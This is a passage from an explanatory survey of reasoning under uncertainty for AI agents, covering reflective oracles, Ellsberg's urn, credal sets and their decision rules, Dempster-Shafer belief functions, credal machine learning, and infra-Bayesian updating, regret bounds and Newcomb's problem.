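- For every randomised strategy, the class has a deterministic one whose every move has at least some fixed probability under the randomised one.
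- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle. With small random changes to the payoffs, the players are almost never exactly indifferent between actions, so they don't randomise and don't learn to predict one another.

### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein break the regress with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program can query whether some program, which may itself consult the oracle, would output heads on a given input with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

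The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting heads is greater than one half, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output tails, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output heads. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

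In matching pennies, Anne and Ben can now ask the oracle which move has the higher expected value, without running each other's programs. If the two values are equal, the oracle can choose at random for them, so they can reach the equilibrium even though neither has a reason of their own to randomise.

The class of strategies computable with this oracle includes all the ordinary computable ones, as well as best responses to beliefs about the whole class. Nachbar's result doesn't apply because the class doesn't meet his condition about deterministic strategies. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because the class is countable, which rules out altering the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers.

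The 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses the oracle to complete the proof. In a known, computable repeated game, Bayesian players with a suitable prior over this class eventually play almost as they would in a near-equilibrium.

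They also prove a result for unknown games, which need not consist of repeated rounds and whose players may not even know at first that the others exist. Bayes-optimal players can fail here because they may explore too little, as AIXI does when it expects exploration to lead to hell, so the theorem covers players that use Thompson sampling instead. In any computable game, the probability that such a player's strategy is within any given positive margin of a best response approaches 1 over time. A best response here means the best the player can do from its current position, so a player that has explored its way into a trap still counts as succeeding if it does as well as it can there.

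All this is possible with limit-computable strategies, meaning strategies that a program can approximate with guesses that eventually converge. Leike and colleagues construct the oracle by searching through tables of approximate answers. At stage k, a table covers the first k questions, with each answer's probability rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). At stage 10, there are already more than 10³⁰ possible tables for just ten questions. The search converges, but nobody can tell when it has run long enough for an answer to be reliable. An agent that stops the search by a computable rule is a computable predictor, so an opponent with enough extra computing power can again do whatever the agent considers less likely.

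The players must also share the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can resolve ties differently, so two agents with different oracles might not be in each other's hypothesis class. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for players in general. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

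## Sets of probabilities instead of one

A universal prior assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis, and the weights depend on the choice of machine. A reasoner with no grounds for preferring one set of weights could keep many sets at once. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. Economists now use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where a reasoner has no grounds to assign a single probability.

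### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on black pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn at random is black. Its expected value is zero if all 60 balls are yellow and 66.67 dollars if all 60 are black. A bet's lower expectation is the smallest expected value it can have given what is known about the urn, so the lower expectation of this bet is zero.

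| Bet pays on | Lower expectation | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| Black | 0 | 66.67 |
| Red or yellow | 33.33 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 66.67 | 66.67 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Each time they choose the bet whose lower expectation is larger. No single prior fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more probable than black. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies the opposite, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets. Risk aversion can't explain the pattern, since every bet pays 100 dollars or nothing.

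In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that such choices are deliberate and orderly, although no probabilities describe them even approximately. He tested Leonard Savage, who made these choices and stuck to them even though his own axioms for rational choice rule them out. A minority choose the opposite bet both times, and no prior fits that pattern either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports an explanation from defenders of a single prior. In Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's view, people are applying habits learned from dealing with others who can rig the odds. Someone who offers a bet on black may have chosen the number of black balls, and a Bayesian with one prior can take that into account. Some experiments have also found the pattern to be less common than researchers usually assume.

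### A set of priors

Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, who did much to develop the alternative, represented a state of belief by a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. For the urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, and the members differ in how they divide the other 2/3 between black and yellow. The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value across the set, and the upper expectation is its largest. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) explains that when the set has finitely many corners, the lower and upper probabilities of any event occur at corners. For the urn, these are the two distributions in which the 60 black or yellow balls are all the same colour, so only those two need to be checked.

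To update, the reasoner drops any member that gave the evidence zero probability and applies Bayes' rule to each of the others. Suppose the reasoner says only that the earlier coin, which is either fair or loaded, has a prior probability between 0.2 and 0.8 of being loaded. Three heads in a row multiply every member's odds for the loaded coin by about four, so the interval becomes 0.51 to 0.94. After ten heads, it is 0.96 to just under 1.

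An interval from 0 to 1 never moves because, however strong the evidence, short of certainty, some probabilities in it start close enough to 0 to stay near it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley replied that total ignorance is a trivial state that nobody should expect to be useful, and that evidence can still move a prior close to it. For example, an interval from 0.01 to 0.99 becomes 0.53 to 0.9999 after ten heads. But someone has to choose the 0.01, and after ten heads the lower end still depends heavily on that choice.

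A set of priors has the same problem as a single prior when all the hypotheses are false. If the earlier coin, which lands heads 70% of the time, gives 70 heads in 100 tosses, every member of the set that initially assigned the loaded-coin hypothesis a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 will then assign it more than 0.98. All of them therefore overvalue a bet on heads, and they agree only because they share a hypothesis class that leaves out the truth. A credal set protects against misspecification only if it is wide enough to contain the true distribution of the data, or at least one that leads to similar decisions.

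### Choosing when the members disagree

With a single prior, each option has one expected utility. With a credal set, it has a range, and the ranges often overlap. Three well-known rules agree that an option is out if some alternative is better under every member, but they differ on what else to reject:

- Maximin, for which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989, chooses the option with the highest lower expectation.
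- E-admissibility, Levi's rule, allows any option that is best under at least one member.
- Maximality, Walley's rule, allows any option unless a single alternative beats it under every member.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example in which no two of these rules agree. Suppose the probability of rain is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent can choose a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry, or a sure 0.4. Maximin takes the sure 0.4, because either ticket's expected value could be as low as 0.25. E-admissibility allows both tickets and rejects the 0.4, because whatever the probability of rain, one of the tickets has an expected value of at least 0.5. Maximality allows all three options, because the rain ticket's expected value is below 0.4 when rain is unlikely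 and the dry ticket's is below 0.4 when rain is likely.

If the agent can also toss a fair coin to pick a ticket, that option is worth 0.5 under every distribution in the credal set, so all three rules reject the sure 0.4. Walley proved that E-admissibility and maximality always agree when the credal set is closed and the set of options, which may include random mixtures like this one, is closed and convex.

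The Dutch book argument for a single probability assumes that an agent buys and sells a bet at the same price. An agent with a credal set can refuse to do either at some prices. Its lower expectation for the bet on black is zero and its upper expectation is 66.67 dollars, so it would pay nothing for the bet and would sell it only for 66.67 dollars or more. Schervish and colleagues prove that, under any of the three rules, no finite set of bets that the agent strictly prefers to not betting can guarantee a loss. Bets that guaranteed a loss would have a negative total expected value under every member of the credal set. At least one of them would then have a negative expected value under some member, so the agent would not strictly prefer it to not betting.

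E-admissibility and maximality often allow several options, so an AI system that used either rule would also need a way to choose among those options. Maximin ranks every option, but it can be extremely cautious when the set of probabilities is wide.

### When learning widens a belief

A reasoner that uses a credal set can become less certain after an observation, whatever the result. This effect is called dilation, and Roger White gave a well-known example in 2010. Suppose the reasoner knows nothing about a claim, so the claim's probability ranges from 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether the claim is true paints over both sides of a fair coin so that the reasoner can't tell heads from tails. They write "yes" on the heads side if the claim is true, or on the tails side if it is false, and "no" on the other side. The coin is tossed and lands with "yes" facing up.

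Before the toss, every member gave heads a probability of exactly 1/2. "Yes" came up, and it is on the heads side only if the claim is true, so a member that gave the claim a probability of 0.9 now gives heads 0.9, and one that gave it 0.2 now gives heads 0.2. Across the whole set, the probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1. If "no" had come up, those two members would have moved to 0.1 and 0.8, and the range would have been the same.

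White objects that the reasoner knows in advance what its interval will be, so it should hold that interval already. One reply is that the word is evidence about the coin for anyone with an opinion on the claim. Someone who is sure the claim is true learns from "yes" that the coin landed heads. Another reply is that the interval leaves out part of the belief. Each probability function in the set still gives heads an average probability of 1/2 across the two words, and the set after "yes" differs from the set after "no", even though both give heads a range from 0 to 1.

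These replies explain the widening, but it can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a ticket costs 4 dollars and pays 10 if the coin landed heads. Before seeing the word, a maximin agent buys the ticket for an expected profit of 1 dollar. After seeing either word, it declines, because the ticket's lowest expected payout is now 0. An agent that foresees this would pay up to a dollar to avoid looking, whereas I. J. Good showed in 1967 that a Bayesian with one prior never expects to lose by getting free information. The agent would do better to decide beforehand to buy the ticket whatever the word. Infra-Bayesian updating, which the next section explains, is designed to keep later choices in line with such plans.

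### Two bets with a sure profit

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no good rule connects sets of probabilities to action. An agent's probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. It knows that it will get two offers in quick succession, and that it will learn nothing about the weather in between:

- Bet A loses 10 dollars if it rains and wins 15 if it doesn't.
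- Bet B wins 15 dollars if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of 5 dollars. But the expected value of A ranges from −5 to 12.50, and that of B from −7.50 to 10, so a permissive rule allows the agent to refuse each bet and end up with nothing. An agent with a single probability always takes at least one, because A is favourable when the probability of rain is below 0.6 and B when it is above 0.4.

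Elga considers several solutions. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its interval, 0.45, but it would then value a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains at exactly 45 dollars, which defeats the purpose of using a set. It could narrow its interval to between 0.6 and 0.8 after refusing A, which would make it accept B. But by the same rule, choosing to wear a raincoat would make it confident of rain. It could also plan to accept B if it refuses A. Elga objects that B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered A earlier, so an agent that cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

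The argument fails against a maximin agent that knows, when offered A, that B will follow. If it accepts A, it will also accept B, because together they guarantee 5 dollars, while A alone could have an expected value of −5. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B and get nothing, so it accepts both. Elga accepts this point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, crediting it to Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, but notes that maximin can still require an agent to pay to avoid information. A maximin agent that doesn't know B is coming refuses both bets.

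*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that rules that merely permit refusing both bets are acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if every decision rule for credal sets failed, the sets might still describe the agent's evidence correctly. The second reply is less useful for building an AI system, because the system has to act on its beliefs.

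### Belief functions

In the 1960s and 1970s, Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed another way to represent partial ignorance. A reasoner divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possibilities, but doesn't have to divide a set's mass among its members. For Ellsberg's urn, red gets 1/3 and the set {black, yellow} gets 2/3. The belief in a statement is the total mass of the sets that guarantee it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets compatible with it. Black has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 2/3, which are also its lower and upper probabilities in the credal set.

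Dempster's rule combines two independent sources that each assign masses to sets of possibilities. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the possibilities the two sets share. If the sets share none, the rule discards the product as conflict. Finally, it scales up the remaining masses so they add up to 1.

Dempster's rule can give a different answer from updating a credal set. Suppose the reasoner learns that the ball from Ellsberg's urn isn't yellow. Dempster's rule gives red a belief and plausibility of 1/3, as if all 60 non-red balls were black. Updating each distribution in the credal set gives red a probability anywhere from 1/3 to 1, because the urn may have no black balls.

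Lotfi Zadeh gave the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the rule multiplies its two probabilities to get 0.0001. It then discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and scales the 0.0001 up to 1, so the combined belief in a tumour is 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

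Some defenders accept this result. If both doctors are completely reliable, one has ruled out concussion and the other has ruled out meningitis, so only the tumour is left. Bayes' rule also gives the tumour a probability of 1 if the doctors' numbers are proportional to the likelihoods of two independent findings. On this view, the mistake is to treat a fallible doctor's zero as certain.

Shafer's remedy is to discount each source. If the reasoner considers each doctor 90% reliable, it multiplies each doctor's masses by 0.9 and assigns the remaining 0.1 to the set of all three diagnoses. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion a belief of about 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01, with 0.05 uncommitted. The result is sensible, but the reasoner needs to know how reliable its sources are.

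Philippe Smets instead left the masses unscaled. His transferable belief model keeps the conflict of 0.9999 on the empty set, as a sign that the true diagnosis may not be on the list. In an open-ended setting, that warning may be more useful than the combined diagnosis. But one can't tell from the number alone whether a diagnosis is missing or one of the doctors is wrong.

### Credal sets in machine learning

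An ordinary image classifier gives one probability for each label. A credal predictor gives a set of these probability distributions, which should be wider when the system has less relevant evidence. Many methods train several networks and use their disagreement to build the set. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that in most leading methods the networks differ mainly in their random starting points, so their disagreement is a poor measure of how much the data leave uncertain. Wang and colleagues instead train networks under different assumptions about how far future data may differ from the training data.

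*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) builds the set from a single trained network. For each new image, the method counts the training images that resemble it in the network's internal representation, weighting each by its similarity. The set is based on the label distributions that explain this evidence nearly as well as the best one, with at least 95% of its likelihood in the main image tests. If the similar images have a total weight of 5 and are all cats, every distribution in the set gives "cat" a probability of at least 99%. If their total weight is only 0.01, the lower limit falls to 0.6%.

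Löhr and colleagues trained a network on photographs of ten kinds of object and tested whether it was more uncertain about images from other collections. The score is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Averaged over three runs, it was 0.931 for a collection of similar photographs and 0.980 for house numbers, slightly above the 0.918 and 0.972 for the best of six other credal methods. A method from *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) that needs less computation scored 0.859 and 0.911. It perturbs the outputs of one trained classifier to find a plausible range for each label. Löhr and colleagues' method had a clearer advantage on corrupted images of blood cells, where its sets grew substantially as accuracy fell, while the rival methods' sets barely changed.

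In their driving simulation, agents choose between a safe detour and a short route through three hazardous cells. The short route has the better average reward, but about 27% of drives on it crash. The agents plan from a fixed dataset with only a few observations of those cells. An agent that maximises average reward always takes the short route. A risk-averse agent, which minimises the average loss in the worst share of outcomes, also takes it if the data contain no crashes, because it estimates the chance of a crash as zero. The credal agent is equally risk-averse but considers every crash probability that fits the data well enough. For example, if it keeps every probability whose likelihood is at least 5% of the highest, then after five crossings without a crash it still considers a 45% chance of crashing on each crossing. It took the detour however many observations it had, and never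 crashed.

This is good evidence that a credal set can prevent the particular mistake of treating an absence of recorded accidents as proof of safety. Results on a larger map were similar, but both maps are simple, and someone had already divided them into cells and named the possible outcomes. Löhr and colleagues also note that their method relies on the quality of the network's internal representation, and they leave open whether the method can have formal guarantees. If a photograph shows an eleventh kind of object, even the set of all distributions over the ten labels contains no correct answer, though its width may be a sign that something is wrong.

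### Ignorance in a universal agent

A credal set can represent a gap in the beliefs of AIXI, the universal agent from the previous section. Some programs in AIXI's prior may run forever without producing another observation, so the probabilities they give to the next observation can add up to less than 1. One common interpretation treats the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose that it can equally represent total ignorance about what comes next. The credal set for this ignorance contains every distribution that divides the missing probability among the possible continuations. They value each policy by its lowest expected utility over this set, which is the maximin rule.

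If the lowest possible reward is zero, the two interpretations give the same values, because the worst continuation gives zero reward forever. Otherwise, they can differ. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Under the death interpretation, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe one. Under the ignorance interpretation, the worst continuation after an interruption gives the lowest reward, 1, at every step. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

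The ignorance interpretation has a mathematical advantage. For a broad class of non-negative utility functions, a program can approximate the agent's value with estimates that only rise towards it, which isn't always possible under the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter also know of no strong argument that missing probability usually matches a real chance of death, but they accept that representing it as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

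## Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning without a true hypothesis

The maximin agent with the painted coin had a good plan but dropped it as soon as it saw some evidence. An agent that acts over a long period needs an update rule without this fault and some assurance that it will learn. Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the mathematics of AI alignment, have been developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory meant to supply both.

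### Hypotheses about part of the world

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains the idea with an infinite sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every bit in an even position is 0. This leaves the odd bits open, so Kosoy represents it as a convex set containing every probability distribution under which the even bits are sure to be 0. The odd bits may be coin tosses, an opponent's choices or the output of a process that no computer can calculate. An agent with this hypothesis can bet on the even bits without betting on the odd ones.

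A Bayesian could average over the set instead, but the average is a single distribution, which gives a definite probability to every odd bit. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy adds that it's unclear how to average over a set with infinitely many dimensions. Her main objection is that an agent can only use distributions it can compute, so a Bayesian agent is certain that the world is simple enough for it to compute. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief", and it is false if the world contains the agent itself or other agents as complex. The grain of truth problem is one result, and Kosoy thinks the solution that uses a shared reflective oracle is fragile.

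An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses, each of which is a set like the one for the even bits. To value a plan, it finds the plan's lowest expected utility under each hypothesis, then averages these numbers using the prior. It therefore assumes the worst only within a hypothesis. Suppose it gives weight 0.95 to a hypothesis under which plan A has an expected utility of at least 10 and plan B at least 6, and weight 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything may happen. If the worst possible outcome has utility 0, the agent values plan A at 9.5 and plan B at 5.7. The second hypothesis adds zero to both values, so it doesn't affect the choice.

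### A bet against a predictor

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates the difference from Bayesian reasoning with a betting game. Two yes-or-no questions, A and B, have independent answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor called Omega knows both answers and can predict how the player would bet on each question. Omega chooses one of the questions and asks it. The player can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

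Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bets affect neither the answers nor Omega's choice of question. Whatever distribution he adopts, he assigns a probability of at least one half to one of the two answers to the question he hears. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 dollars by betting on that answer, so he always bets. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so he wins a quarter of the rounds and his true expected value is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 dollars per round. Gelb describes this as a Dutch book, although Bob is practically certain to lose money only over many rounds.

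Gelb's infra-Bayesian player, Ingrid, uses a credal set. It contains every distribution that gives the two answers their correct chances, however Omega chooses the question. If she plans to bet yes on both questions, one member of the set gives each of these four cases a probability of 1/4:

| Answer to A | Answer to B | Omega asks | Result of betting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A | Wins 1.10 |
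| Yes | No | B | Loses 1 |
| No | Yes | A | Loses 1 |
| No | No | A | Loses 1 |

Under this member, betting is worth −0.475 dollars. For every other pair of bets, some member makes betting just as bad. Refusing is worth zero under every member, so Ingrid refuses. Her refusal depends on Omega's ability to predict her. If she could choose her bet with a coin toss that Omega couldn't foresee, she would be right half the time whatever Omega asked, and betting would be worth 0.05 dollars under every member.

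A Bayesian can reply that Bob should model how Omega picks the question. If Bob considers it likely enough that Omega picks whichever question he will get wrong, he also refuses. He can start out doubting this and learn it from his losses. If he loses 75 of the first 100 rounds, the odds of this hypothesis against an indifferent Omega rise by a factor of about 480,000. Bob must give up the assumption that his bets and Omega's choice are unconnected, but that assumption is wrong against a known predictor.

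This reply works for the game because Bob needs only a rough rule about Omega, not a full model. It works less well when nobody has thought of the right rule. Ingrid's set already covers every way Omega might choose, including ways she could never compute.

### Infradistributions

Credal sets are enough for a single decision like Ingrid's. For an agent that updates, Kosoy and Appel use a more general object, built from affine measures, or a-measures. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, define an a-measure for finite problems as a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, neither of which can be negative. Its value for a payoff f is

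value of f = λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and its value for a payoff is the lowest that any member gives. By convention, a payoff certain to be 0 has a value of 0, and one certain to be 1 has a value of 1. A credal set is the special case in which every member is an ordinary probability distribution, with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0.

Kosoy prefers an equivalent definition that doesn't mention sets. It defines an infradistribution as a rule that assigns a value to every payoff and meets two main conditions. Raising a payoff never lowers its value, and a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the average of their separate values. Ellsberg's urn shows why a mixture can be worth more. The lower expectation of a 100-dollar bet on black is zero, and so is that of a 100-dollar bet on yellow. But combining half of each bet pays 50 dollars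 on either colour, which has an expected value of 33.33 dollars however many of the 60 balls are black.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

A maximin plan may balance a loss in one branch against a gain in another. If the agent then updates each member of its credal set separately, it discards the branch that didn't happen, and the plan can stop looking best. Infra-Bayesian updating keeps a record of that branch:

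1. Fix the payoff of every complete history, including the histories that the observation will rule out. These payoffs depend on what the agent planned to do there.
2. In each a-measure, keep the probabilities of the histories that fit the observation, without scaling them back up to a total of 1.
3. Multiply the probability of each ruled-out history by its payoff, and add the total to the offset.
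4. Shift and rescale all the a-measures in the same way, so that certain payoffs of 0 and 1 again have values of 0 and 1.

For an a-measure with scale λ and offset b, the second and third steps give

new scale = λ × (probability of the observation)

new offset = b + λ × (expected payoff from the ruled-out histories)

where a history that fits the observation counts as zero in the second line.

With the painted coin, "yes" means heads if a certain claim is true and tails if it is false, and "no" means the opposite. The agent knows nothing about the claim. It has 4 dollars, which is the price of the ticket that pays 10 dollars on heads. The plan of buying the ticket regardless of the word is worth 5 dollars under every member of the agent's set, so the agent adopts that plan.

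The coin then shows "yes". Checking the two extreme members, which give the claim probabilities of 1 and 0, is enough to find the worst case. Under the first, "yes" means heads and rules out tails, where the ticket would have paid nothing, so the offset is 0. Under the second, "yes" means tails and rules out heads, which had a probability of 1/2 and would have left the agent with 10 dollars, so the offset is 5. Both members now have a scale of 1/2.

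| Choice after "yes" | Value if the claim is true | Value if the claim is false | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | ½ × 10 + 0 = 5 | ½ × 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 |
| Keep the 4 dollars | ½ × 4 + 0 = 2 | ½ × 4 + 5 = 7 | 2 |

The fourth step would change all these values without changing their order. The agent buys the ticket, as it planned. Without the offsets, it would have kept the 4 dollars.

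The scale reflects the probability each member gave the observation. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a member gave the observation a probability of 0.01, its scale falls to 0.01, and the agent's later choices can change that member's value by at most 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a member that gave it a probability of 0.5. If the set has only one member, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

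The offset depends on the agent's payoffs, so two agents with the same initial beliefs and evidence can end up with different infradistributions if their goals differ. Under Bayes' rule, goals don't affect beliefs. An infra-Bayesian agent must also work out what payoffs it would have received in situations it knows did not occur, which may take a lot of computation. And an agent that has found a mistake in its earlier reasoning may not want to stay consistent with that reasoning.

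### What such an agent can learn

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves bounds on how quickly an agent can learn when its models use credal sets. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an action, sees an observation, and calculates a reward between 0 and 1 from the two. A model assigns each action a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over observations. The model is true if, in every round and after any history, the environment draws the observation from some distribution in the set for the chosen action. The environment can use a different distribution from the set each time and can react to everything the agent has done. Several models can be true at once.

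Each model has a maximin value, the highest expected reward that any action can guarantee if the model is true. The agent's regret against the model is T times this value, minus the total reward the agent can expect in the worst environment the model allows.

Suppose a robot can deliver parcels through a corridor or a crowded lobby. One true model puts the chance of success at 70% or more in the corridor and anywhere from 20% to 90% in the lobby. The model's maximin value is 0.7, so over the long run a robot with low regret will succeed in nearly 70% or more of its deliveries, even if people in the lobby learn to get in its way. If a second true model puts the chance in the lobby at 85% or more, the robot must do nearly that well. An agent with low regret against every model therefore comes close to the best guarantee that any true model offers.

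For tasks with T episodes of H steps each, S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound on regret that grows like H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. An earlier bound by other researchers grows like T^(2/3). Halving the average regret per episode takes four times as many episodes under the new bound and eight times as many under the old one. The new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is better only when T is large.

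They also characterise the classes of models for which an agent can keep its regret below T raised to some power less than 1. Whether this is possible depends on a quantity they call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how much reward an agent might still miss if the truth is one of the models it can't yet tell apart from its current estimate. It is small when the agent can always find actions that either earn a good reward or help it distinguish the models.

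All of this requires at least one model in the class to be true, which is still a form of realizability, but a much weaker one, because a true model can leave most of the environment undescribed. A model must also hold in every round, whatever the agent did before. If one wrong turn can break the robot for good, every true model has to allow for complete failure in later rounds, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. The maximin value is also a modest benchmark. Researchers often measure regret against the best policy in hindsight instead, but for some problems of this kind that regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

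Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows like √T when the agent can't observe which distribution nature picks.

Appel and Kosoy's framework builds on robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states and the probabilities of moving between them after each action. The robust version replaces each probability distribution with a set of distributions, and the environment may follow the worst one. Most research on learning in robust processes assumes that each set contains every distribution within a fixed distance of a central one, and that the agent trains on the central one, usually in a simulator. Appel and Kosoy drop both assumptions. Their sets can have any convex shape, and the agent learns in the real environment which of the sets in its class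 are correct.

### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with a few outcomes and no lasting states. The agent stores only the corners of an infradistribution, because the worst case always occurs at a corner and updating never creates new ones. They tested it mostly on two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms, with different chances of a reward. When they gave it a single a-measure, it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

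In an interval bandit, an unknown process sets each arm's chance of reward anew before every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It never switches, even if the first arm keeps giving higher rewards, because that arm's chance could drop to 0.3 before any pull. Its regret can reach 0.3 per pull, if the true chances are 0.7 and 0.4. A Bayesian agent that is certain the chances are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls the first arm, and its regret can reach 0.5 per pull, if they are really 0.3 and 0.8.

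This comparison favours the infra-Bayesian agent because Aryal and colleagues chose Bayesian priors that put all their weight on one corner of the permitted range. They concede that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the range would also choose the second arm. They argue that the intervals alone don't determine a prior, so the Bayesian has to add an assumption.

The trap bandit involves some real learning. One arm has a 0.7 chance of paying 1 and the other a 0.3 chance, and the agents don't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all. In a risky world, the better arm sometimes costs 1,000 instead. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better but treats the choice between safe and risky worlds as Knightian uncertainty. The Bayesian agent gives the risky world a prior probability. The table gives results for Bayesian agents that always choose the arm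 with the highest expected reward:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. The trapped arm looks like a safe one until a catastrophe occurs, so the agent keeps pulling it. A single loss of 1,000 would prove that the world is risky, but that loss is the catastrophe the agent needed to avoid.

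Aryal and colleagues call the 1% prior misspecified, but that agent's hypothesis class includes the risky world with positive weight. The experiment therefore tests a bad prior, whereas infra-Bayesianism is meant to handle the absence of a true hypothesis. The prior also has to be very bad for a Bayesian to risk the trap. The regret figures imply that the trap had about a 1% chance of going off on each pull. At that rate, a Bayesian who knows which arm is better avoids the trap as long as it gives a risky world a probability above 4%.

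In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led it to pull the worse arm about 99 times in 100, so it earned less than half of the available reward. It never learns that the world is safe, because it avoids the only arm that could provide the evidence.

None of these problems involves planning over several steps, continuous quantities or a large hypothesis class, and Aryal and colleagues list all three as future work. They also note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They measure regret against an agent that knows the true environment, which is a harder standard than the maximin value Appel and Kosoy use. Their program also differs from the algorithm in Appel and Kosoy's theorems.

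### Newcomb's problem

An agent can't have a complete model of something that predicts it perfectly, so Kosoy regards problems with predictors as a special case of missing hypotheses. In the best known, Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains a small sum. A predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one. Taking both boxes yields more than taking one, whatever the closed box contains, yet agents that take only the closed box end up richer.

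Kosoy's agent treats the prediction as Knightian uncertainty and gets an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. A wrong prediction is therefore never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right and takes one box. This assumption never conflicts with what the agent sees, because a perfect predictor makes no mistakes.

Kosoy first introduced the infinite reward as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later replaced it with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event. The lowest value over an empty set is infinite by convention. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* uses probabilities that add up to less than 1 and interprets the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction.

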